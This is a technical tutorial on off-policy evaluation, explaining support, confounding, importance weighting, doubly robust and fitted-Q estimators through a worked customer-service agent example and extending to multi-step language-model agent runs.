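# Off-policy evaluation of actions never taken in the logs, and what simulators miss

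## What a log of past behaviour can and cannot show

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using records made while a different rule was running. It belongs partly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, and partly to the statistics of cause and effect. Researchers use it where using an untested rule could be costly or risky; Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, name education, medicine, consumer marketing and robotics. The method is limited because each record shows only what followed the action taken, not what would have followed another. If the old rule never took a particular action, the records contain no results for it.

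### Terms and a running example

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *logging policy* is the one that produced the data (many papers call it the behaviour policy), and the *target policy* is the new one to be evaluated. A *reward* is a number that scores the result of an action, and the *value* of a policy is the average reward it would earn in deployment. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) treats a complete record as the situation, the action, the reward and the *propensity*, which is the probability with which the logging policy chose the recorded action in that situation. *Support*, also called overlap or positivity, means that the logging policy gives a nonzero probability to every action the target policy might take.

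Suppose a software agent has handled 1,000 customer-service tickets. It can send a standard reply, offer a refund or close the customer's account. It sent the standard reply on 800 tickets, 400 of which were resolved, and offered a refund on the other 200, 180 of which were resolved. It never closed an account. With a reward of 1 for a resolved ticket and 0 for any other, the logged success rate is 580 out of 1,000, or 0.58, which estimates the value of the logging policy.

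We assume for now that a random draw picked the action on every ticket, whatever the complaint. The probabilities are then 0.8 for a reply, 0.2 for a refund and 0 for closing the account, so a target policy that ever closes an account lacks support in the log.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Statisticians describe the missing information as *potential outcomes*, the results that each available action would have had on the same ticket. Here they are Y(reply), Y(refund) and Y(close). The ticket has all three before the agent acts, and the agent's action determines which one we observe.

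| Ticket | Action taken | Y(reply) | Y(refund) | Y(close) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reply | 1 | ? | ? |
| 2 | reply | 0 | ? | ? |
| 3 | refund | ? | 1 | ? |
| 4 | refund | ? | 0 | ? |
| Average of the visible entries, all 1,000 tickets | | 0.5 | 0.9 | none |

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, describes the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Nobody can observe two potential outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect of an action on that unit. One of his two ways around this is to assume that a unit stays the same from one moment to the next. Someone who flicks a light switch on and then off usually believes they know what the switch does, because they assume the room has not changed in between. That assumption doesn't work for a pupil who has spent a year on one arithmetic course, because the pupil cannot go back and spend the same year on another.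 Customer tickets are more like the pupil, since a customer who has been offered a refund cannot return to not having been offered one.

Holland's other way is statistical, and off-policy evaluation depends on it. It gives up on the single unit and asks for an average over many, which different units can supply between them. In the notation of Narita and colleagues, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a | X) · Y(a) ],

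where X is the situation, a runs over the actions and E is the average over tickets. For the logging policy this comes to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. A policy that refunds every ticket has the value E[Y(refund)], and because a random draw chose the 200 refunded tickets they are a fair sample of all 1,000, so 0.9 is a reasonable estimate. That policy has never run, yet the log is informative about it.

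### Two worlds with the same log

The last column of the table is entirely empty, and it can't be filled in from the other columns. The proof uses two imagined worlds with the same customers and complaints. Each ticket's Y(reply) is the same in both worlds, and so is its Y(refund). Closing the account always resolves the ticket in world A, so Y(close) is 1 for every ticket, but it never does in world B, where Y(close) is always 0.

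If the logging policy runs in both worlds with the same random draws, the two logs are identical. On each ticket the policy chooses a reply or a refund, so the log records Y(reply) or Y(refund), which are equal in the two worlds, and never Y(close). An estimator is a calculation on the log, so it must return the same number in both worlds. The true value of closing every account is 1 in world A and 0 in world B, so the estimate is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

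A more cautious target policy is little easier to evaluate from the log. Suppose it closes the account on 10% of tickets, chosen at random, sends the reply on 70% and offers the refund on 20%. Its value is 0.63 in world A and 0.53 in world B. The logging policy's value is 0.58, halfway between the two, so we can't tell from the log whether the change would be an improvement.

Narita and colleagues call a value *identified* when the joint distribution of situations, actions and rewards determines it uniquely, so that an infinite log would be enough to calculate it. The value of closing accounts is not identified. Sachdeva and colleagues apply a similar construction to programs that learn a policy from logs. In their example, every unsupported action earns the highest possible reward and every supported action earns the lowest. They prove that a common learning method can still choose only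 supported actions, however much data it has. To tell world A from world B, an analyst needs something from outside the log: an assumption about what closing an account resembles, an experiment, or a simulation.

### Four obstacles

A log can fail to show an action's effects in four ways. The agent may never have tried the action, or may have tried it for reasons that nobody recorded. The action may lead to later situations that the log does not contain, or it may change how other people behave. Any one of these problems can occur without the others.

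An action can be common in the log and still never have been tried in some situations. Suppose the agent had offered refunds on exactly the tickets that mentioned a double charge. Refunds would still make up a fifth of the log, but they would have no support on complaints about late delivery. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) calls the situations in which the logging policy gives an action zero probability the no-overlap region for that action. Langford, Strehl and Wortman show in *Exploration Scavenging* that evaluation can be impossible when the logging policy chooses actions based on the situation. Such gaps are common. The online marketplace Mercari, whose data Narita and colleagues analysed, used a fixed rule without randomness to decide which customers received a coupon. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that in a recommender system with a large catalogue of films or music,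 the logging policy may support only a small percentage of the titles.

Unrecorded reasons for an action can bias an estimate even when the log has many examples of that action. Suppose that the refunds in the ticket example were not assigned at random, and that a supervisor favoured customers who sounded friendly on the phone, which the log doesn't record. Suppose also that 180 of those 200 customers would have accepted any answer, and that a refund makes no difference to anyone. The log still records 200 refunds and 180 resolutions among them, so the naive estimate is still 0.9. But refunding everybody would resolve those 180 tickets and the same 400 of the remaining 800, which gives a value of 0.58. The customer's friendliness is a *confounder*, something that influenced both the logged action and its outcome.

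*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) retells a comparison of two kidney-stone treatments with 350 patients each. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. But surgery did better both for patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and for those with large stones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall rate because doctors had mostly given it to patients with small stones, who were easier to cure. If the records had left out stone size, an analyst would have recommended the wrong treatment and had no warning of the mistake.

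The stone size was recorded in that example, but such factors often are not. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, describe patients who arrive in hospital with sepsis and may also have an undiagnosed heart condition. The condition can delay the sepsis diagnosis, and so the antibiotics, and it also makes the sepsis harder to treat. They note that the value of a new treatment policy cannot be identified if nothing limits the influence of such unrecorded factors. Automated systems in technology companies also act on features that nobody logs. A true random draw with recorded probabilities removes this obstacle, which is why the ticket example began with one.

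A ticket is rarely over after one action, so an action missing from the log can lead to later situations that are missing too. A customer locked out of an account may write again from another address or dispute the charge with the bank. The log holds no such conversations, so it provides no evidence of how the agent would handle them or how they would end. Language-model agents take many steps in a row, so their runs quickly diverge from the logged ones. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, took runs in which one language model tried to repair software bugs, rebuilt the environment at a chosen step and let a different model carry on. After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the logged one in 74–77% of cases, against 6–35% when the original model carried on from the same point. On average, only 3–8% of the remaining logged steps still described a situation that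 the new run had reached. This was a small pilot, with two small models and 30 tasks per run, so the percentages may not hold for stronger systems, but each action would still change what the agent sees next. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the same mismatch as the core difficulty, because logged runs are not representative samples of the runs a new model would produce.

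A random draw over tickets does not account for how people will change their behaviour in response to a new policy. The 0.9 success rate for refunds comes from customers who dealt with an agent that refunded one ticket in five. If the agent refunds every complaint, customers will find out, and some people without a complaint will file tickets next month to get a refund. Bottou and colleagues met this problem in Bing's advertising system. Too many irrelevant adverts can train users to ignore adverts, and advertisers revise their bids according to what the adverts bring in. Each page has a tiny effect, but the combined effect becomes measurable after a few weeks. Their analysis of single pages therefore assumes that the outcome of one trial does not affect the others, which they call an isolation assumption. They ask how the system would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser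 reactions". They acknowledge that the assumption holds only up to a point, and recommend tracking user and advertiser satisfaction separately.

### Why a longer log does not help

More data of the same kind reduces sampling error. With 200 refunds, the standard error of the 0.9 success rate is about two percentage points; if the agent goes on to handle a million tickets in the same way, it falls to about 0.07 of a point. But the log still contains no account closures and no exchanges with locked-out customers, and every ticket comes from a customer used to the old agent. If friendly customers were getting the refunds before, they still are, so the longer log estimates the success rate more precisely, but for the wrong group.

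Bottou and colleagues captured this distinction by reporting two uncertainty intervals. One reflects the limited sample and narrows as the same experiment continues. The other reflects conditions that the logging policy barely explored, and if it is wide, they advise changing the experiment. They tested the method on 22 million Bing result pages, collected over five weeks while the system randomly varied the score an advert needed for a prominent place. Even with that many pages, the second interval widened sharply when they made estimates for scores outside the range tried. By the same reasoning, the owner of the service agent would learn more about account closures from a few hundred assigned at random than from another million replies and refunds, though customers might react differently once closures became routine.

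### The average and the single case

Off-policy evaluation estimates what would have happened on average under a different policy, not what would have happened to one ticket. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines the quantity to be estimated as an expected total of potential rewards, averaged over the courses of events that the target policy would produce. A randomised experiment can check this average, but no experiment can check what a refund would have done for ticket 2, which has already had its standard reply.

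A change with no average effect may still have harmed many people. *What's the Harm?* (2022) gives the example of a website test in which half the users shown the old version click, and so do half of those shown the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have won over half the users and put off the other half. The averages are the same in both cases.

The ticket figures leave the same kind of doubt, even with the random draw restored and sampling error set aside. Out of every 100 tickets, a reply would resolve 50 and a refund 90. A refund could resolve 40 of the 50 tickets on which a reply fails, as well as every ticket that a reply would resolve. It could also resolve all 50 but fail on 10 that a reply would have resolved, say because an offer of money offends a customer who wanted an apology. Both cases give a net gain of 40 tickets and produce the same log. The customer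 behind ticket 2, whose standard reply failed, can therefore learn that a refund would have worked for at least four in five people in her position, but off-policy evaluation does not estimate whether it would have worked for her.

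## Estimating a single decision by reweighting and modelling logged outcomes

Off-policy evaluation is easiest when each decision stands alone. A ticket arrives, the agent acts once, and the log records one reward. Researchers call this setting a *contextual bandit*, after the slot machine, whose player sees only the payout of the lever they pulled. Suppose the owner of the service agent wants to know how it would do with 40% standard replies and 60% refunds. The logged agent chose at random, with probability 0.8 for a standard reply and 0.2 for a refund, so both actions have support but appear in the wrong proportions. An analyst can reweight the logged outcomes to correct the proportions, predict the missing outcomes with a model, or do both.

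### Reweighting the records

The *importance weight* of a record is the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by its propensity. If π is the target policy and μ the logging policy, the weight is w = π(a | x) / μ(a | x). A reply has a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, because the target policy would send half as many, and a refund has a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. *Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) multiplies every reward by its weight and takes the average over the n records:

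V̂_IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ.

The 400 resolved replies contribute 400 × 0.5 = 200 and the 180 resolved refunds contribute 180 × 3 = 540. Unresolved tickets add nothing. The estimate is 740 / 1,000 = 0.74, well above the old policy's 0.58.

IPS is unbiased, which means that its average over many logs of the same kind equals the true value. The proof takes two lines:

E[w · R] = E[ Σₐ μ(a | X) · (π(a | X) / μ(a | X)) · Y(a) ]

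= E[ Σₐ π(a | X) · Y(a) ] = V(π).

In the first line, action a appears with probability μ(a | X) and contributes its weight times its outcome. The two μ terms then cancel, which leaves the definition of the target policy's value. The first line fails if an unrecorded confounder links the choice of action to the outcome, and an action with a propensity of zero drops out of the sum. The proof does not depend on how rewards vary between situations, so the analyst does not need a theory of why customers are satisfied.

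The idea comes from survey statistics. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, proposed an estimator for surveys in which some members of the population are more likely to be selected than others. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* explains that the estimator divides each sampled value by that member's probability of being in the sample, so a household with a 1-in-100 chance of selection counts for 100 households. In the ticket example, the population is the whole column Y(refund) and the sample is the 200 refunded tickets, of which 180 were resolved. Each had a 0.2 chance of selection and counts for five, which gives an estimate of 180 × 5 = 900 resolved tickets out of 1,000. IPS does this for each action's column and combines the results in the target policy's proportions.

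### What large weights cost

The variance of the IPS estimate is (E[w²R²] − V²) / n. Because the weight is squared, a few heavily weighted records can dominate the variance. In the ticket log, the 0.74 estimate has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for the old policy's success rate on the same 1,000 tickets. If the old agent had refunded only 1% of tickets, about ten refunds would carry a weight of 60 each and the standard error would be about 18 points. According to *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026), weighting suffers most from variance when logs are small and sets of actions are large.

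The standard error can mislead when weights are extreme. Analysts usually build a confidence interval by assuming that an average of many records follows a bell curve, but a few very large terms break that assumption. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which presents a test-bed built from banner advertising logs, warns that the assumption probably fails in that data for banners with four or more slots.

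A common summary of the damage is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

In the example, the weights add up to 800 × 0.5 + 200 × 3 = 1,000 and their squares to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9 = 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, half the size of the log. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) follows the statistician Art Owen in rejecting an estimate when the effective sample size is below 1% of the log. This rule is lenient, since the log with 1% refunds would pass with an effective sample size of about 28.

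The formula also uses only the weights of records that exist, so it cannot detect missing support. The policy that closes one account in ten has an effective sample size of 997 out of 1,000 on this log, but the missing support lowers its average weight to 0.9, when it should be 1.

### Taming the weights

Part of the variance of IPS comes from chance variation in how often the old agent took each action. The old agent should refund about 200 tickets in 1,000, but suppose it refunded 220, with the same success rates as before: 198 of 220 refunds and 390 of 780 replies. IPS now gives 0.789, which is inflated because the weights add up to 1,050 instead of 1,000. Using IPS to estimate the failure rate from the same log gives 0.261, so the two rates sum to 1.05.

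The *self-normalised* estimator divides by the total weight instead of the number of records:

V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

This gives 789 / 1,050 = 0.751, and the success and failure estimates again sum to 1. With 200 refunds the estimate is 0.74, as before, but the standard error falls from 3.4 points to about 1.6. The estimate is now biased because the divisor is random. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) show in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* that this bias vanishes as the log grows and that the estimate always stays within the range of the observed rewards.

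Swaminathan and Joachims wanted that guarantee because of a problem they call *propensity overfitting*, which appears when a program searches through many policies for the one with the highest estimate. Adapted to rewards, their example has k situations and k actions, and the logging policy picks actions uniformly. The right action earns 2 and any other earns 1, so no policy can be worth more than 2. If no situation occurs twice in the log, the search can find a policy that repeats the logged action for each one. Every record then has a weight of k, and the IPS estimate for this policy is at least k. With 100 actions, the estimate is at least 100. Self-normalising keeps it between 1 and 2.

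Self-normalising works badly when very few records match the target policy. If only one record has a nonzero weight, the estimate is that record's reward, whatever its propensity was. The method also assumes an average weight of 1, which no longer holds when the target policy chooses actions outside the log's support. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that a learning program can then raise its estimated reward by moving away from the observed data. For choosing between candidate policies, *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) computes a lower bound on each policy's value around the self-normalised estimate, so that a high but uncertain estimate isn't enough for a policy to be chosen.

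Recent tests of self-normalising, which compare mean squared error (squared bias plus variance), are mixed but mostly favourable. In *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026), self-normalising reduced variance by more than it raised squared bias, and it helped most with long ranked lists, where weights become extreme. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) found synthetic cases in which it changed the error little or made it slightly worse. The estimator that did best in those tests weights each record by its outcome instead of its action. In the ticket log, a resolved ticket would get the average weight of all resolved tickets, 740 / 580 or about 1.28, and an unresolved one would get 260 / 420 or about 0.62. The estimate is still 0.74, but no record has a weight of 3. When outcomes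 are more varied than "resolved" and "unresolved", the analyst has to fit a model to estimate these averages, and that model can be wrong.

Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, argue that the field should replace self-normalising as its default. Their alternative subtracts a constant baseline β from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

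V̂_β = β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − β).

Any β fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the weights average 1. The variance is smallest at β* = Cov(w, wR) / Var(w), which is 0.98 for the tickets. Jeunen and Gupta prove that, in large logs with bounded weights, self-normalising behaves as if β were the policy's own value, which is 0.74 here and usually not the best choice. The difference for the tickets is small, with a standard error of 1.5 points at β* against 1.6 for self-normalising, but it can be large when the two policies differ a lot. Estimating β* from the same log introduces a small bias, of the same order as that of self-normalising, which can be removed by estimating β* on one part of the log and the value on another. Jeunen and Gupta still describe self-normalising as a stable and convenient default for very small logs.

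*Clipping* is blunter. The analyst sets a ceiling M and cuts every larger weight down to it:

V̂_M = (1/n) Σᵢ min(M, wᵢ) rᵢ.

Lower ceilings reduce the variance and increase the bias. With M = 2, a refund counts for 2 instead of 3, the standard error falls from 3.4 points to about 2.3, and the estimate falls to (200 + 360) / 1,000 = 0.56. That is below the old policy's 0.58, so clipping makes the new policy look worse than the old one when it is actually much better. When rewards are never negative, clipping can only lower the expected estimate, and it tends to lower it most for policies that depart furthest from the log. This suits an owner who fears a bad change more than a missed improvement. The lost weight also indicates how large the error could be. The clipped weights sum to 800, not 1,000, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the true value could be up to 0.2 higher than the estimate,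 before sampling error. A floor under the propensities has a similar effect, and *Offline Contextual Multi-armed Bandits for Mobile Health Interventions* (2020), a case study on emotion regulation, uses one.

### Modelling the rewards

There is a limit to what clever weighting can achieve. Wang, in *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild*, presents a result from joint work with Agarwal and Dudík on problems with a rich variety of situations. If we know nothing about expected rewards except that they are bounded, then in a large log no estimator can guarantee a mean squared error much below

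(1/n) · ( E[w²σ²] + E[w²R²_max] ),

where σ² is the random variation in the reward and R_max is the largest expected reward. IPS already achieves this up to a constant factor. To do substantially better, the analyst has to know something about the rewards, for instance that similar complaints respond similarly to a refund.

The *direct method* puts such knowledge into a fitted model r̂(x, a), which predicts the reward for each action in each situation. The analyst predicts every action's reward for every logged ticket and averages the predictions in the target policy's proportions:

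V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · r̂(xᵢ, a).

If the model predicts the two logged averages, 0.5 for a reply and 0.9 for a refund, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. The estimate uses no importance weights, so its variance is low, and the model will produce a prediction even for situations that are not in the log.

The direct method can be biased. Suppose the analyst uses a heavily smoothed model that pulls estimates for rarely tried actions towards the overall success rate, and it predicts 0.7 for refunds. The direct method then gives 0.62. If the model is too simple for the real pattern, a longer log will not correct it, and the narrow confidence interval around 0.62 does not reflect the error. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, add that analysts usually fit the model without reference to the target policy. The model may therefore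 be accurate for actions common in the log and poor for those the new policy would choose more often. Wang notes that standard practice in recommendation and online advertising amounts to the direct method, and expects its bias to be non-trivial because real reward models are always somewhat wrong.

### Combining the two

Dudík, Langford and Li brought to policy evaluation a form of estimator that statisticians had proposed for regression in the 1970s. The *doubly robust* estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses the weighted log to correct it:

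V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) · r̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

With the smoothed model, the first part gives 0.62. That model predicts 0.7 × 200 = 140 resolutions among the refunded tickets, but the log has 180. The 40 extra resolutions have a weight of 3 each, so they add 120 / 1,000 = 0.12. The model is right about replies, so those need no correction. The estimate is therefore 0.62 + 0.12 = 0.74.

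The estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the reward model is right. If the propensities are right, the weighted predictions r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ) for the logged actions have the same average as the first part of the formula, by the argument that proved IPS unbiased. The predictions therefore cancel, however bad they are, leaving the weighted rewards. If the reward model is right, the errors rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ) average zero for each action in each situation, so they still average zero when multiplied by wrong weights, leaving the model's prediction.

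The table shows the four combinations for the ticket log. The wrong reward model predicts 0.7 for refunds, and the wrong propensities are 0.7 for a reply and 0.3 for a refund. The true value is 0.74.

| | Direct method | IPS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Reward model wrong | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Propensities wrong | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Both parts wrong | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

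The last row follows from a bias formula in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015), which also covers logging policies whose probabilities change over time. When the probabilities are fixed, the bias is the target policy's average of (1 − μ/μ̂) · Δ, where μ is the true propensity, μ̂ is the propensity the analyst uses, and Δ is the reward model's error. For refunds that is 0.6 × (1 − 0.2/0.3) × (−0.2) = −0.04. Because the formula multiplies the propensity error by the reward model's error, the bias is very small when both are small.

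Large errors in both the propensity and the outcome model can make the doubly robust estimate worse than the direct method's. If the analyst put the refund propensity at 0.05 when it was really 0.2, each refund would have a weight of 12. The doubly robust estimate with the smoothed model would then be 1.10, which is impossible for a success rate and much further from the truth than the direct method's 0.62. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) addresses a related failure in estimating the whole distribution of rewards, not only the average. Its doubly robust estimates of probabilities can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the method forces them back into it.

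When the propensities are right, the doubly robust estimator's main benefit is lower variance, because it weights only the part of the reward that the model failed to predict, whereas IPS weights the whole reward. For the tickets, the standard error falls from 3.4 points to 1.5 with the right model and to 1.6 even with the smoothed one. When Dudík, Langford and Li estimated average visits to a web portal, the doubly robust estimator's typical error was on average 13.6% lower than IPS's. But the large weights remain, and they multiply the randomness in which individual customers accept a refund, which even a perfect reward model cannot predict.

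The guarantees also require the analyst to keep some data separate. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues assume that the reward model is fitted on separate records, such as one half of a split log. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) adds that the target policy must not depend on the evaluation records either, and that this also applies to IPS. An owner who tunes a new policy on last month's tickets should therefore evaluate it on different tickets.

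Wang describes a different combination, called SWITCH, which uses weighted records for actions whose weight is below a threshold and the reward model for the rest. With a threshold of 2, the replies contribute 0.2 from the log and the refunds contribute 0.6 times the predicted success rate. The total is 0.74 with the right model and 0.62 with the smoothed one. The model's bias therefore enters the estimate only through the high-weight actions, where weighting would be least reliable, whereas clipping effectively replaces part of the rewards for those actions with zero.

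A reward model can also make estimates unstable. Some logging policies learn as they run, so their probabilities change from record to record and the early data may differ from the late data. For such logs, *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) warns that a reward model fitted as the data arrive may never converge. In its experiments, a simpler estimator without a reward model was consistently competitive with doubly robust ones, and in several cases more stable.

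### When nobody recorded the propensities

A program that draws its actions at random can record the probabilities it used, but human staff can't do this for their own decisions. Wang lists missing probabilities among the main practical difficulties, along with human operators who overrule the system. When the probabilities (propensities) are missing, the analyst has to estimate them, usually by fitting a model that predicts the action from the recorded situation.

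Suppose people had handled the 1,000 tickets, with the same totals as before. Half the complaints were about a double charge and half about a late delivery.

| Complaint | Refunds | Of which resolved | Replies | Of which resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double charge (500) | 180 | 171 | 320 | 64 |
| Late delivery (500) | 20 | 9 | 480 | 336 |

An analyst who uses the overall shares, 0.8 and 0.2, as propensities gets 0.74 again. But staff refunded 36% of double charges and only 4% of late deliveries, and refunds worked much better for double charges because people with late parcels mostly wanted the parcel. When propensities are estimated separately for each complaint, the weight of a refund is 0.6 / 0.36 = 1.67 for a double charge and 0.6 / 0.04 = 15 for a late delivery. The IPS estimate falls to 0.60, just above the old 0.58. The effective sample size falls to 192, and the 20 refunds for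 late deliveries account for 30% of the total weight.

Averaging the weights within each group can reveal the analyst's first mistake. Weights based on the overall shares average exactly 1 over the whole log, which hides the mistake, but they average 1.4 among double charges and 0.6 among late deliveries. Neither this check nor a propensity model can account for an unrecorded confounder.

Estimated propensities are sometimes better than the true ones. In the earlier log with 220 refunds, the true propensities gave an estimate of 0.789, but the observed shares, 0.78 and 0.22, give 0.74, because they correct for the chance difference between how often each action was taken and its true propensity. This works when there are many records for each kind of situation. With hundreds of recorded features, the analyst must use a fitted model, and its errors make the weights wrong. These errors matter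 most for rare actions. For example, estimating a propensity as 0.02 when it is really 0.04 doubles the weight of every such record.

Several recent methods try to make estimates less sensitive to this. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) addresses outliers in the weighted rewards and noisy propensities, such as those for logs produced by people, by replacing the ordinary average with one less influenced by very large values. Zhu (2026), in *From Weighting to Modeling*, builds the weights from a flexible statistical model instead of dividing by a propensity, and reports bias as low as IPS's with typically much lower variance. Adding reward predictions reduced the variance further. Spear, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits*, aim for an estimate that is bounded, like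 the self-normalised one, but keeps the simple additive form of IPS. They report the clearest gains when the model of the logging policy is wrong.

### Planning the log in advance

An owner who expects to evaluate new policies later can choose a logging policy that will make those estimates more precise. If the old agent had picked between replies and refunds with equal probability, the IPS standard error for the 40/60 policy would have been 1.6 points instead of 3.4, from the same number of tickets. The split that gives the lowest IPS standard error for this target policy is about one third replies and two thirds refunds. That is slightly more refunds than the target policy makes, because refunds earn more reward and so contribute more to the variance.

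Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study this choice in general and describe a trade-off between reward and coverage. A log that concentrates on high-reward actions gives estimates with less variance, but it may hold too little data on other actions a future policy could take. They derive the best logging policy for an owner who knows the target policy and the rewards, one who knows neither, and one who has only rough estimates. An owner who has not yet decided what to test would have to spread the draws more widely, so some customers would receive answers that the old agent rightly avoided.

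## Estimating long sequences of decisions, including those of language-model agents

Suppose the service agent now handles each ticket as a conversation, and the log stores a *trajectory*, the full sequence of situations, actions and observations in one run. If a new agent asks for an order number where the old one sent a standard reply, the customer's next message will be different, and so will the agent's next choice. For the same reason, according to *SAPD* (2026), which proposes a way to train language-model agents on recorded runs, the usual training methods need a live environment to generate new runs. An analyst with only a log has to work out how often the target policy would have followed each recorded trajectory, or predict where the target policy's own trajectory would have led.

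### Weights that multiply

Let hₜ be everything the agent has seen by step t. The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor: the policy's probability of each action given hₜ, and the environment's probability of each observation given the history and the action. The environment's factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel when we divide one trajectory probability by the other. What remains is

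w = ρ₁ · ρ₂ · … · ρ_T, where ρₜ = π(aₜ | hₜ) / μ(aₜ | hₜ).

*Trajectory-level importance sampling* multiplies the total reward of each run by w and averages over the runs. It is the one-step IPS estimator applied to a whole run instead of a single action, so the analyst needs support and correct propensities at every step.

An action at turn 5 cannot change a reward that arrived at turn 2. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, used this to build *per-decision importance sampling*, which weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

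V̂_PD = average over runs of Σₜ (ρ₁ · … · ρₜ) · rₜ.

Leaving out the later ratios causes no bias, because each has an average of 1 under the logging policy, whatever came before it. Csáji (2006) adds in the lecture notes *Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that an estimator built from separate rewards is easier to update step by step. Precup and colleagues compared four new algorithms with the one existing method of their type and found improvements, but only for programs that keep a separate table entry for each situation, an approach that is of little use when the situation is a conversation.

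The per-decision version helps most when rewards arrive early. If the only reward is a 1 at the end for a resolved ticket, it gives the same estimate as the trajectory-level version. It can also do worse. If every run earns one point at step 1 and loses it at step 2, the trajectory-level estimate is 0 on any log, while the per-decision estimate varies with the weights.

### Fifty two-way choices

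Suppose a run has 50 steps with two choices at each, and the logging policy chooses by tossing a fair coin. If the target policy favours one choice 60/40, the weight at each step is either 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 or 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The average weight is 1, and the average squared weight is (1.44 + 0.64) / 2 = 1.04. For an 80/20 target, the weights are 1.6 and 0.4, and the average squared weight is 1.36. Because the coin tosses are independent, the average squared weight for the whole run is the product of the averages at each step, which is 1.04^50, or about 7, for the 60/40 target and 1.36^50, or about 4.8 million, for the 80/20 target.

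| Steps | Mean squared weight, 60/40 target | Mean squared weight, 80/20 target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 22 |
| 25 | 2.7 | 2,180 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 4.8 million |

If the log has 10,000 runs and half succeed regardless of the choices made, the standard error of the estimated success rate is about 1.8 percentage points for the 60/40 target. For the 80/20 target it is about 1,500 percentage points, although a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing that error to 1.8 points would take about 7 billion runs.

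The estimate is still unbiased, but only because enormous estimates from very rare logs offset the low estimates from most others. A typical logged run has 25 choices of each kind, which gives it a weight of 0.000014 against the 80/20 target. More than half of the target's own runs would contain at least 40 favoured choices, and those have weights above 15,000. About one logged run in 84,000 has that many, so a log of 10,000 runs has an 11% chance of containing one. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) also attributes the method's large variance to rare events. Self-normalising does not solve this, because one run may have nearly all the weight.

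### Predicting the rest of the run

*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids the product by learning a prediction. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and following the target policy from then on. If s′ is the next situation, then

Q(s, a) = E[ r + Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′) ].

The analyst sets Q to zero, calculates the quantity inside the brackets for every logged step, and fits a regression that predicts it from s and a. The fitted function becomes the new Q, and the analyst repeats these steps until Q at the start of a run accounts for rewards through the end. The target policy's estimated value is the average Q of the actions it would choose in the opening situations.

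Suppose the service agent has two turns. It opens with a question or a standard reply, which leaves the customer calm or annoyed, and then sends a reply or offers a refund. The target policy always asks a question and then offers a refund. In the log, second-turn refunds resolve 95% of tickets from calm customers and 70% from annoyed ones, so the first regression estimates those two rates. If a question leaves 80% of customers calm, the second regression estimates the target policy's resolution rate as 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. Because the first regression uses every second-turn refund, including those that followed a standard reply, the method can return an estimate even if no logged run contains a question followed by a refund. Importance sampling would then have no runs to reweight.

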